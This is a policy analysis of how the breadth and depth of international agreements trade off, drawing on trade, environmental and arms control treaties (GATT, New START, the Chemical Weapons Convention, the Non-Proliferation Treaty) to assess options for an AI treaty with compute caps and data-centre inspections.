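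GATT membership was therefore not based on a state's appetite for free trade, and this is not unusual. Davis and Pratt (2020) examined 231 economic organisations between 1949 and 2014 and found that security ties influenced which states joined, both at the founding and later, and which stayed. Governments often admit a state because it is an ally. That may be sensible foreign policy, but the gain can lie outside the agreement, and the new member may still weaken the rules.

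GATT also made decisions differently. It worked by consensus, so one reluctant newcomer could block a new rule, which it could not do alone if a two-thirds majority were enough.

The EU may not confirm the sequencing argument, and GATT may still count against it. If we decide after the fact that every success met the conditions and every failure broke one, no evidence could refute the argument. A fair test would judge how well each organisation met the conditions before looking at how deep it became, and none of these studies did so.

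Research on other organisations is also inconclusive. Julia Gray and Jonathan Slapin, in the collection on the EU, surveyed experts on regional economic organisations and found no relationship between the number of members and depth. Larger organisations had more ambitious goals, and may seem shallower than they are because they fall further short of those goals. But the survey compared organisations at one moment, so we can't infer from it whether they would have been deeper if they had admitted their members in a different order.

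The EU evidence suggests that an agreement can add members gradually without becoming shallow if applicants have to change their laws before they enter and reluctant members can be outvoted. According to Gray and colleagues, applicants must negotiate their way through 170,000 pages of existing EU law. Few international agreements could require anything like that, because few offer as much in return.

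### Are governments moving towards AI regulation?

Some proposals for AI agreements would also start with a small group of states and add others later. The sequencing argument supports them only if the governments that now resist regulation are likely to want more of it later. Signatures on statements of principle are poor evidence of that, since a government can sign without changing anything. Better evidence would be national laws that restrict AI companies, funding for regulators to enforce those laws, or consent to outside checks on a country's own developers.

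Up to 2025, governments moved both toward and away from commitments on AI. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the American government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The United States, the United Kingdom and China all signed a declaration on AI risks at a British summit in November 2023, but fifteen months later, at a summit in Paris, China signed the closing statement and the other two refused. Even in the EU, which passed a broad AI law in 2024, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone some of the law's requirements for high-risk systems.

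Governments could still converge quickly. A serious accident might persuade reluctant ones that they need limits, much as the discovery of the ozone hole strengthened the case for cutting CFCs. But AI is also becoming more valuable to companies and armed forces, which makes limits harder to accept. Founders can't tell which pressure will be stronger, but the sequencing argument depends on a trend they can predict. If American policy swings towards regulation, the next election could swing it back.

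Starting with the willing is also harder for AI because it matters which states join first. Each of the nine states around the sea discharges the same amount when it has no limit, so any five make a useful start. Frontier AI developers, however, are concentrated in the United States and China. If neither country is among the most willing, the founders' strict limits will apply to few of these developers. If the founders invite the two countries anyway, they are choosing members by importance rather than willingness, and the argument for starting with the willing no longer applies.

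The greatest problem with adding states later is probably that it can take too long. China applied to rejoin GATT in 1986 and did not get into the WTO until 2001, partly because members halted the talks after the Tiananmen Square massacre. The European Community took 15 years to admit its first new members. A group that wanted to limit frontier AI could not wait that long for other states to join, because an outsider might build a dangerous model in the meantime.

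A cap on training would also weaken over time, even if members never voted to loosen it. Suppose that each year, better methods halve the computing power needed to train a given model. If members set the cap at a tenth of what a dangerous model would need today, then after a little over three years a developer could train that model within the cap. To prevent this, members would have to halve the cap every year.

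Here the two-thirds rule would work against the founders. In the eight-member group around the sea, the three newcomers have too few votes to loosen the limit but enough to block any tightening. The founders of an AI agreement could reduce this danger by writing a schedule of future cuts into the treaty before admitting anyone else, much as the Community's members deepened their cooperation before enlarging. Changing the schedule would then take a two-thirds vote, so reluctant newcomers would have to win over some founders to stop the cuts. But the founders would have to guess years ahead how fast AI will improve, and a schedule that turned out too slow would be just as hard to change.

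## Which treaty terms reduce participation and which increase it

The founders of an agreement choose its terms as well as its members, and governments may react very differently to a numerical limit, a right of inspection and a promise of money. To find out which terms deter states and which attract them, Bernauer and colleagues counted how many states had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006. The counts ranged from 1 to 180.

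They read the treaty texts and recorded whether each contained a given feature. A treaty with a numerical target, such as an emissions limit, counted as having specific obligations, however strict or lax the target was. They tried finer scales but dropped them because many categories were nearly empty and the coding became less reliable. Their statistical model controls for how long each treaty had been open, what it was about, and whether it protected something countries share, such as the atmosphere. The ranges in the table follow from the standard errors they report.

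| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Specific targets | −30 percent | −49 to −4 |
| Monitoring | +6 percent | −22 to +43 |
| Enforcement | +6 percent | −22 to +44 |
| Dispute settlement | +29 percent | +1 to +65 |
| Assistance to all members | +79 percent | +21 to +165 |
| Assistance to developing countries | +648 percent | +362 to +1,111 |
| Its own secretariat | −34 percent | −56 to −3 |

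Each percentage compares two treaties that are alike in everything the model includes except one feature. If a treaty without numerical targets would get 100 ratifications, a similar treaty with them would get about 70. Adding a procedure for settling disputes would raise that by 29 percent, to about 90. The 648 percent increase for assistance to developing countries means about 7.5 times as many ratifications. A treaty could go from 20 ratifications to 150, but one that already had 100 could not reach 750, because there are only about 200 states. The figure suggests that assistance matters a lot, but it is a poor forecast for any particular treaty.

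The researchers expected a secretariat to attract members, since it can help poorer governments with information and advice, but treaties with one attracted fewer. They suggest this is because ambitious treaties are more likely to create a secretariat. The effect loses significance when they leave out protocols and keep only the 143 main treaties. The gain from dispute settlement came mainly from treaties that send disputes to an outside body, such as the International Court of Justice. Treaties that decide by unanimity did not get more ratifications than others, which counts against the argument that consensus is needed for broad membership.

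The model predicts 64 ratifications for the Kyoto Protocol, against 109 in the data, and 145 for the Montreal Protocol, against 164. (Benedick had already counted 168 for Montreal by 1999, so the data must have gaps.) The researchers coded the two protocols identically on every feature, so the model predicts about eight ratifications a year for each. It correctly ranks Montreal higher, but only because Montreal had been open ten years longer. The features do not include Montreal's ban on trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty.

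### Depth as several features

Bernauer and colleagues conclude that scholars should stop treating depth as one quantity. A treaty with strict limits and no inspectors is hard to rank against one with vague duties and many inspectors, and governments may object to one but not the other. A single score combining all the features could show no effect on membership even if every feature had one, because those that attract states could offset those that deter them.

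This is a useful correction, but the researchers define depth too broadly by also counting assistance and dispute settlement. Assistance lowers the cost of membership for poor states and raises it for the states that pay. If assistance counts as depth, evidence that poor states like to receive money will be taken as evidence that deep treaties attract members.

None of the features measures how much states had to change, so the results cover only the aspects of depth that a reader can check for in a treaty's text.

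### Why monitoring seems to cost nothing

The researchers infer that governments don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more members. Their result on monitoring matters most for an AI agreement, but it is also their weakest. The estimated effect of monitoring on membership is close to zero, but the range is wide enough that monitoring could be reducing a treaty's membership by a fifth.

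Bernauer and colleagues concede that most of the monitoring and enforcement clauses may be little more than nominal. They coded the Kyoto Protocol as having both kinds of clause on the evidence of a standing committee of its member governments. If one monitoring clause in ten had real force and each of those halved its treaty's membership, the average loss across all monitoring clauses would be only 5 percent, far too little for a study of this size to detect.

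A harder problem is that negotiators choose the terms with participation in mind. For example, 20 negotiations might cover easy subjects and 20 might cover hard ones. Each easy treaty would get 100 ratifications with or without inspections, while each hard treaty would get 100 without inspections but only 30 with them. Negotiators who foresee this will put inspections only into the easy treaties. Every treaty then gets 100 ratifications, and a researcher who compares them will find that inspections make no difference to participation, even though adding them to a hard treaty would have reduced its ratifications by 70.

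Bernauer and colleagues reply that if bargaining removed everything states disliked, treaties would all get similar numbers of ratifications, and they don't. They also found similar effects among rich and poor countries, large and small ones, democracies and autocracies. But the variation in ratifications shows only that negotiators sometimes misjudge what states will accept, or don't always aim for the most members. Negotiators could still have chosen carefully which treaties to put inspections in. The researchers accept that they cannot fully rule this out, and that they have probably underestimated how much specific targets deter states and may have underestimated the deterrent effect of monitoring and enforcement too. Their sample includes only concluded treaties, so it also leaves out any talks that broke down over inspections.

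### Later studies

Spilker and Koubi (2016), two members of the same team, reanalyzed the data with a different method and got a less hopeful result. Their paper, *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, covers about 160 countries and 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000. For each year in which a country could still ratify a treaty, they recorded whether it did, for a total of 538,036 observations. They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring and enforcement, and dispute settlement.

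A country's odds of ratifying a hard treaty in a given year were almost 24 percent lower than its odds of ratifying a soft one. For example, a country with a 5 percent chance each year of ratifying a soft treaty has a 40 percent chance of ratifying it within ten years. For a similar hard treaty, the ten-year chance is about 33 percent.

The result held when Spilker and Koubi required only one of the three features, and when they required all three. But it doesn't show which feature deters states, and one of them, dispute settlement, attracted members in the earlier study. Spilker and Koubi also acknowledge that their measure captures how precise the rules are, not how far states must change their behaviour.

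Following countries year by year corrects a flaw in the earlier estimates, which assumed that a treaty gains members at a steady rate. In practice, fewer willing states remain as a treaty ages, so an old treaty has a lower yearly average than a recent one with the same final membership. If treaties with assistance are mostly recent, the earlier method overstates the effect of assistance. In Spilker and Koubi's estimates, assistance to developing countries raises the yearly odds of ratifying by about 73 percent. That isn't directly comparable with the earlier 648 percent, and it may be too low, because they also control for how many states have already joined. If assistance attracts the first members and others follow them, that control removes part of the effect of assistance from the estimate. Assistance still helps in both studies, but the larger figure is not a sound basis for planning.

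The odds of ratifying were also about a third lower in countries whose constitutions require more than a simple majority of legislators to approve a treaty. These countries include the United States, where two-thirds of the Senate must consent, but the result is not due to the United States alone.

Findings on precise targets conflict. *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of this literature by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, describes a study by Leinaweaver of 55 regional and global agreements. Agreements with precise targets had more ratifications, perhaps because the targets made the commitments more credible. Agreements that required a minimum number of ratifications to enter into force also had more members. Bellelli and colleagues still judge that stricter treaties generally deter states from joining.

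Part of the disagreement may come from combining treaties that give every member the same duties with treaties that do not. *Differentiation in Environmental Treaty Making* (Barros Leal Farias and Roger, 2023) separated the two and found that greater depth went with fewer members where a treaty had no easier terms for developing countries, and with more members where it did. Gilligan's model predicts this result, which is the most direct statistical support the model has. But only 6 percent of environmental treaties have such terms, which would be 12 in a sample of 200, so a few large treaties could be responsible for the reversal. Spilker and Koubi report that differentiated obligations did not explain their own result, but they checked only whether such treaties changed the average, not whether strictness has a different effect within them.

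The most useful study for the problem of terms being chosen to suit the members is *Using trade provisions to make environmental agreements more dynamic* (2025). Morin, Laurens and colleagues counted the states that joined each of 647 environmental treaties after it had taken effect. They assume that these states had no part in the original negotiations and had to accept the existing terms.

In the conference version of the paper, each additional type of trade restriction in a treaty was associated with about 15 percent more late members and about 23 percent more amendments. The researchers checked 183 amendments and found that nine in ten clearly or probably strengthened environmental protection or the bodies responsible for it. Clauses that encourage trade had no such association. Funding, technical assistance and easier terms for developing countries were each associated with more late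 members. Compliance and enforcement mechanisms again made no measurable difference.

Trade restrictions can increase participation in a treaty. For example, members of the convention that manages Atlantic tuna restrict imports of tuna caught by ships registered in non-member countries. Shipowners who lost access to those markets put pressure on their governments, and Belize, Honduras, Panama and others reformed their fishing practices and joined.

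A trade restriction of this kind should attract more states when the founders' markets are large. Consistent with this, a treaty whose founders had twice the combined national income of another's gained almost 90 percent more late members. After controlling for the founders' income, the researchers found a weaker and only marginally significant association between trade restrictions and the number of late members.

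Even with late joiners, it is hard to establish that a treaty's terms caused the difference in participation. Founders can write terms with future members in mind, and they may add trade restrictions mainly where the harmful thing is traded, such as ivory or hazardous waste. The association survives when Morin and colleagues control for a treaty's subject. This control helps, but its categories are broad, such as pollution and fisheries. Böhmelt (2026), in *Dynamic environmental agreements and lower income countries*, uses the same 647 treaties and warns that correlating a treaty's design with its later development may confuse cause and effect.

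The number of states a treaty is open to may also matter. Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab (2023), in *An empirical analysis of participation in international environmental agreements*, found that regional agreements were two and a half times more likely to be ratified than global ones. They counted a country as staying out of an agreement only if it had been eligible to join. The finding doesn't support small groups in general, because neighbours tend to share a river or a sea and to have dealt with one another before, whereas the states that matter most for frontier AI are rivals on opposite sides of the Pacific.

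### Inspectors in data centres

The evidence on assistance is the most consistent in these studies, but it is less relevant to the states that matter most for an AI agreement. Bernauer and colleagues found a stronger effect among the poorest quarter of countries. Money and technical help might bring a hundred such countries into an AI agreement, and some of them may later host large data centres, but it would not bring in the United States or China. A count of ratifications gives every state equal weight, so an AI treaty that gained fifty members and lost the United States would look like a success by that measure.

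Trade restrictions are more promising, because they could affect states with their own data centres. Members that controlled the supply of advanced chips could refuse to sell them to non-members, much as the tuna convention's members closed their markets. This would have little effect unless the founding members included the main chip producers.

The near-zero result for monitoring should not be applied to AI agreements at all, because it comes from environmental treaties with weak monitoring. A clause that gave inspectors real access to a data centre would put trade and state secrets at risk, and those treaties provide almost no evidence of how governments would react to that.

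Fear of exposure might keep some governments out of a treaty with inspections, but inspections could also give others a reason to join. A government that fears a rival will cheat may refuse any cap on training unless its own inspectors can check the rival's sites. Spilker and Koubi expected hard terms to matter less where members can answer a violation in kind, which is difficult with pollution. It is easier with inspections, because a state that refuses inspectors can expect to lose access to the other side's sites. Governments probably differ in whether they fear exposure or cheating more. Arms control is a better guide than environmental law, since some arms control treaties have let foreign inspectors into military sites.

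## Inspection in arms control treaties with few and many parties

States have accepted intrusive inspection both in a two-party arms control treaty and in treaties that nearly every state has joined. New START let American and Russian inspectors onto each other's nuclear bases, but the inspections stopped in 2020 and the treaty expired in February 2026. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty each have about 190 parties, and both have active inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has almost as many parties but has never had inspectors.

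| | New START | Chemical weapons | Nuclear non-proliferation | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 2 | 193 | 191, counting North Korea | Nearly 190 |
| What inspectors may see | Missile, submarine and bomber bases | Declared weapons sites and chemical plants; any site after a challenge | Declared nuclear material; more places under a voluntary protocol | Nothing |
| How often | Up to 18 times a year on each side | 241 industry inspections in 2019; no challenge ever | Around 3,000 visits a year | Never |
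| Who decides | The two governments, by agreement | Inspectorate; a council of 41 states can stop a challenge | Inspectorate, under a board of 35 states that can vote | Members, by consensus |
| What states have refused | All inspections in Russia from 2022 | No formal challenge to refuse | Special inspections in North Korea; the protocol in Brazil and others | A draft inspection system, in 2001 |

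### Two parties, and no inspections after 2020

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) lists ten inspections a year at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At sites with deployed weapons, inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains, but inspectors had to be able to count them.

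The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington, counted 35 Russian sites open to inspection, so the average site could be inspected about every two years. Both sides used their inspection rights heavily at first. By October of the treaty's second year, the United States had carried out 14 inspections and Russia 12, according to an official tally, *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. But START I, an earlier treaty that came to have five parties after the Soviet Union broke up, was more intrusive in one respect, because it also provided for continuous monitoring of a Russian missile factory. New START had fewer parties but dropped this monitoring.

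The two countries suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They could not agree on how to resume them, and in August 2022 Russia prohibited them, citing difficulties with its own access to American sites, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* recounts. In February 2023 Russia also suspended its part in data exchanges. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that President Putin's conditions for returning included an end to American support for Ukraine. Inspections took place for only about nine of the treaty's fifteen years.

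Without Russian data, the U.S. State Department (2025) could not report the size of Russia's forces or certify that Russia was complying. American officials thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit in 2024. They could not overrule Russia's refusal, because the treaty's commission acted only by agreement between the two delegations. One refusal also ends the whole inspection system in a two-party treaty, whereas inspectors turned away by one member of a large treaty can still work in the other member countries.

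Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's numerical limits for another year if the United States did too. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026 without an American reply. Russia then said it would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did, but inspections did not resume.

The United States says it wants a treaty that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and also deals with China's growing arsenal. China replied in February that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage, and that the two larger nuclear powers should cut first. Adding a single party could therefore prevent a deal. The American proposal would also be harder to verify. The Congressional Research Service expects a limit on every type of warhead to require intrusive checks.

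The presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Their declaration, which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published as *Full text* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but sets no limits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that there is no timetable either. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) identifies a possible opening in President Xi's statement before the meeting, which left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it negotiates.

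### Chemical weapons: inspectors almost everywhere

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans a whole class of weapons for every member. States that had such weapons had to declare them and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watched. The inspectors verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, much of it at military sites in the United States and Russia, and the last declared stocks were gone by July 2023. A nearly universal treaty can therefore get inspectors into the military sites of great powers.

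Inspectors also visit private chemical plants, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. About 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so the 241 visits in 2019 reached roughly one in twenty. New START allowed inspections of each Russian site at about ten times that rate.

The convention's most intrusive provision is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, and that state has no right to refuse. The organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The host may protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment or removing papers, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to show it is complying.

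No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though members have suspected others of violations. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and investigators later concluded that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 but never used the challenge procedure. A government that issues a challenge may reveal how it learned of a site, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. It may also face a challenge in return.

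The United States has protected itself against that possibility. It proposed very open challenge inspections in 1984 but retreated from that position in 1991. Its 1998 law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the convention gives members no such right. The convention's routine inspections therefore make it deep in practice, but members have not yet used the challenge procedure.

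### Biological weapons: no inspectors in a large group or a small one

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans biological weapons but created no body to check compliance. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary states, secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years after joining. Members agreed in the 1980s to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, but many send none. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

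Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the visits would put military and commercial secrets at risk and still fail to catch cheats.

The talks worked by consensus, so large membership may have helped prevent inspection, but it can't be the whole explanation, because an attempt among only three states also failed. In 1992 the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites. Several visits took place, including one by Russian officials to an American drug company, which disliked the experience. Russia would not open its military laboratories, and the visits ended within a few years.

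Biological weapons are by their nature hard to inspect for. A vaccine laboratory can look much like a weapons laboratory, and it can quickly grow a dangerous stock from a tiny sample. Inspectors would have to visit many sites and examine each closely, and in doing so they could also learn a company's methods or the gaps in a country's defences against disease.

### When proof of compliance exposes secrets

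Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, analysed this problem with a model of just two states, one of which might arm in secret. The other might respond by attacking or by building up its own forces. A deal would spare both states the arming and fighting, but its inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating without revealing so much else that the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned.

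If we leave out the lower value that states place on future gains, the two requirements are roughly

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ T and M + T ≤ S.

S is what the two states save together by avoiding conflict. T, the temptation to cheat, is the chance λ that secret arming succeeds in a given period times the gain from success, minus the cost of trying. τ is the chance that inspectors detect an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, and M is the military advantage that the inspecting state gets from the inspectors' access.

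Suppose S is 20, arming costs 1, and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of gaining 100. The temptation is then 9. Inspectors must detect at least 39 percent of attempts and can give their own side an advantage of at most 11. If the weapon is worth 200 instead, the temptation rises to 19, and inspectors must detect at least 94 percent of attempts while giving their side an advantage of at most 1. More valuable weapons therefore need more thorough inspections and leave less room for exposing secrets.

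Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Thorough enough monitoring would reveal the cheating at once, and the other state could respond just as it would have without a deal. When inspections also expose secrets, the two states may be unable to agree on any level of access. Inspections therefore have to detect cheating without exposing too much else, and neither requirement refers to the number of parties.

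A larger membership could raise or lower the risk that inspections expose military secrets. With more members, secrets may reach more governments. But in a two-state treaty, the inspectors come from the rival, the government a state least wants to learn its secrets. A large treaty can instead hire inspectors from many countries and forbid them to report anything except whether the state complied. Coe and Vaynman list an outside monitor like this among the ways to ease the conflict between verifying compliance and protecting secrets, provided both sides trust the monitor.

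Iraq had good reason to distrust the United Nations inspectors who searched the country for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons after the Gulf War of 1991. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams, and the United States was covertly helping Saddam Hussein's opponents try to overthrow him. The places the inspectors most needed to see included the palaces where Saddam lived and the offices of the service that both hid weapons programmes and guarded him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to these places. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

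States can avoid the problem if they can check one another's compliance without sending inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships because spies could easily see them under construction. Spies might not notice that a cruiser was somewhat too heavy, but they would notice a new battleship. The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. The British Admiralty feared that inspections would reveal dangerously low stocks of war material. During the Cold War, satellites made it possible to limit missiles in fixed silos without on-site inspections.

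The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles shows how inspections can be designed to protect military secrets. These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could miss them. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, which the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors would learn too much about American weapons plants. The final treaty allowed inspections only at selected sites. At a missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The covers placed over warheads during New START inspections served much the same purpose.

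This evidence for the theory is good but not conclusive. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases and had to judge how seriously each government took the risk of exposure. In the Soviet case, the political leaders decided that inspections would do little harm at about the time they came to want a deal, and wanting a deal may have led them to that decision. But the theory does explain why the United States, an open society that often pressed for inspections, backed away from its own proposals on missiles and chemical weapons.

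Data centres would be easier to inspect than biological laboratories in one way, because the largest are hard to hide. But some hold commercial and military secrets on the same machines, and how many of those secrets an inspection would expose depends partly on the methods inspectors use.

### Why nuclear inspections could spread so widely

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China may keep nuclear weapons for the time being. All other members must renounce them and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all their nuclear material. The five let the agency inspect only the civilian facilities they volunteer. The treaty's division is an extreme form of the differentiated obligations in Gilligan's model, with the heaviest duties on the weaker states.

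The heavy duties place very little burden on most of those states. About 100 have so little nuclear material that a special protocol suspends most routine inspections. The treaty formally imposes deep obligations on them but seldom affects what they do. Inspection matters most in the few dozen states with nuclear industries, such as Japan, Germany and Canada.

Those states had more to lose, and they received more in return. Members could buy reactors and fuel for peaceful purposes, and many also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Each could feel safer if its neighbours accepted inspection too. Since 1992 most exporters of nuclear equipment have strengthened the incentive by requiring any buyer without recognised nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities, although they made an exception for India in 2008.

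The great powers also applied pressure. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in the 1960s, but neither wanted more states to have nuclear weapons, and they wrote much of the treaty together. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for weapons. South Korea depended on American loans and troops, and the United States used that dependence to stop the purchase. India, Israel and Pakistan refused to join the treaty and all built nuclear weapons, so it failed to bind some of the states that mattered most.

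Winning broad membership also meant weaker inspections. West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets. The standard inspection agreement of the early 1970s therefore limited routine access to selected points where nuclear material passes through a declared plant. Both countries then ratified the treaty, but inspectors had little chance of finding plants that a state had not declared. Iraq took advantage of this in the 1980s by running a secret weapons programme, partly on the same site as facilities that the agency was inspecting. This is evidence of a trade-off between breadth and depth, though it arose from the need to satisfy two important industrial states and not from the number of members.

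After discovering Iraq's programme, the IAEA's members wrote the Additional Protocol of 1997. It requires a state to report more of its activities and lets inspectors visit more places, sometimes at two hours' notice. Accepting it is voluntary, and more than 140 states have done so, but Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have not. The deeper inspections therefore cover fewer states than the treaty does, though far more than any small group of parties would include.

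Some states have also refused access. In 1993 the IAEA's board demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, announced its withdrawal from the treaty and eventually built nuclear weapons. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 and suspended cooperation with the agency in 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Iranian officials accused the agency of helping to bring about the attack. Whether or not the accusation was fair, other governments may now take the military risks of inspection more seriously.

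The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was meant to limit such risks. Coe and Vaynman point out that it provided thorough monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. They argue that complete access might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept.

An AI agreement could copy only part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's method. Strong states could press weaker ones to open their data centres to inspectors in return for chips, as they did with nuclear sites in return for reactors and fuel. But if the agreement exempted the United States and China, as the nuclear treaty exempts the leading nuclear powers, most frontier developers would not be inspected. Pressure from a stronger power is unlikely to make either country accept inspections.

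### From four treaties to a larger sample

Four cases are enough to disprove a rule that is supposed to hold without exception. The chemical convention alone shows that a universal treaty can have intrusive inspections, and New START and the failed biological visits show that a small membership doesn't guarantee them. The chemical and biological conventions have almost the same number of parties, but only the chemical convention has intrusive inspections, so breadth can't explain that difference.

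We can't infer from these cases how breadth affects inspection on average. They are famous treaties on different weapons from different decades, and each one's history might explain its result. We also don't know whether a smaller chemical weapons convention would have had stricter challenge inspections that members actually used, or would have failed because Russia or India stayed out. The cases also exclude negotiations that produced no treaty, and Coe and Vaynman mainly argue that most attempts at arms control fail.

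*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) used a random sample of agreements on several subjects, including security, which avoids the problem of choosing famous cases. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) analysed the same sample and found that agreements with more founding members tended to be deeper on paper, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. This may be because large groups need more detailed rules, as their members know and trust one another less.

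The finding concerns only depth on paper, and it was a side result in a study of why some negotiations take longer than others. A subject that attracts many states may also need more rules, regardless of how many states join.

The study's main result is that agreements with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with a fixed or short term. The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons fit this pattern, although they differ in many other ways. The United States and Russia negotiated New START in about a year and gave it a ten-year term, which they could extend only once, by up to five years. The chemical convention took more than a decade to negotiate, but it has no end date.

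## How broad and how demanding existing AI agreements are

None of the main international agreements on AI lets foreign inspectors into a data centre or limits what a country may train. That is unsurprising for the agreements that include nearly every state, but it is also true of those with ten members or fewer. The table shows the status of the main agreements in late 2026.

| Agreement | Who takes part | Binding? | What governments agreed to do | Checks |
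|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | No | Discuss policy and receive scientific reports | None |
| UNESCO recommendation | 194 members | No | Follow ethical principles | Members' own reports |
| Bletchley summit declaration | 28 countries and the EU | No | Cooperate on identifying risks | None |
| G7 Hiroshima process | 7 countries and the EU | No | Encourage developers to follow a code of conduct | Developers' own reports |
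| Network of AI safety institutes | 9 countries and the EU at its launch | No | Compare test methods and run joint tests | None |
| Council of Europe convention | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | Yes, once in force | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy | Members' own reports and national oversight bodies |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 37 signatories | Yes, once in force | Pay contributions and cooperate on training, technology and standards | None |

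### Voluntary terms in groups of every size

The United Nations General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who review evidence on AI's capabilities and risks but don't prescribe policy. The other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum for all UN members to discuss civilian AI. It first met in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that neither body can produce binding rules and that governments are not discussing a UN treaty on AI. The panel might still help lead to a treaty, since shared evidence can change what governments want, as it did with the ozone layer.

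Hoxtell (2025) notes in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that UNESCO's voluntary recommendation is just as broad, since it applies to all 194 members.

The smaller groups have not gone much further. The declaration from the 2023 British summit at Bletchley Park commits its signatories to little more than working together to understand the risks of frontier AI. Later summits also ended with non-binding statements. In the Hiroshima process, the G7 governments published a code of conduct in 2023 asking developers to test their models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. These requests are more specific than those made at the summits, but companies are free to ignore them, and those that take part report on their own compliance.

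The network of AI safety institutes, which dates from November 2024, links government bodies that study and test advanced models and work together on better methods. Of the existing agreements, it comes closest to sharing safety tests, but no member has to hand over its results, and institutes often need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. Companies made the commitments in the White House Accord of September 2026, so it is not an agreement between states.

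### China's open organisation

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more signed at the end of that month. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37 signatories, with 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any EU member.

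Any state may apply to join WAICO, and the founding agreement sets no conditions. Members are to train one another's experts, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and coordinate their rules and technical standards. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It is very shallow by the standard of the five obligations, because its members don't have to share safety tests, declare computing sites or limit what their companies do.

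WAICO's procedures would suit a more ambitious organisation. A meeting needs two-thirds of all members, and if they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 37 members, a meeting would need 25 states, and if all 25 voted, 17 could carry a decision. A few reluctant members therefore could not block everyone else, the way a few countries have in the plastics talks. Magliveras thinks that WAICO could eventually produce binding rules, but for now it has no strict duties that a majority could vote to tighten.

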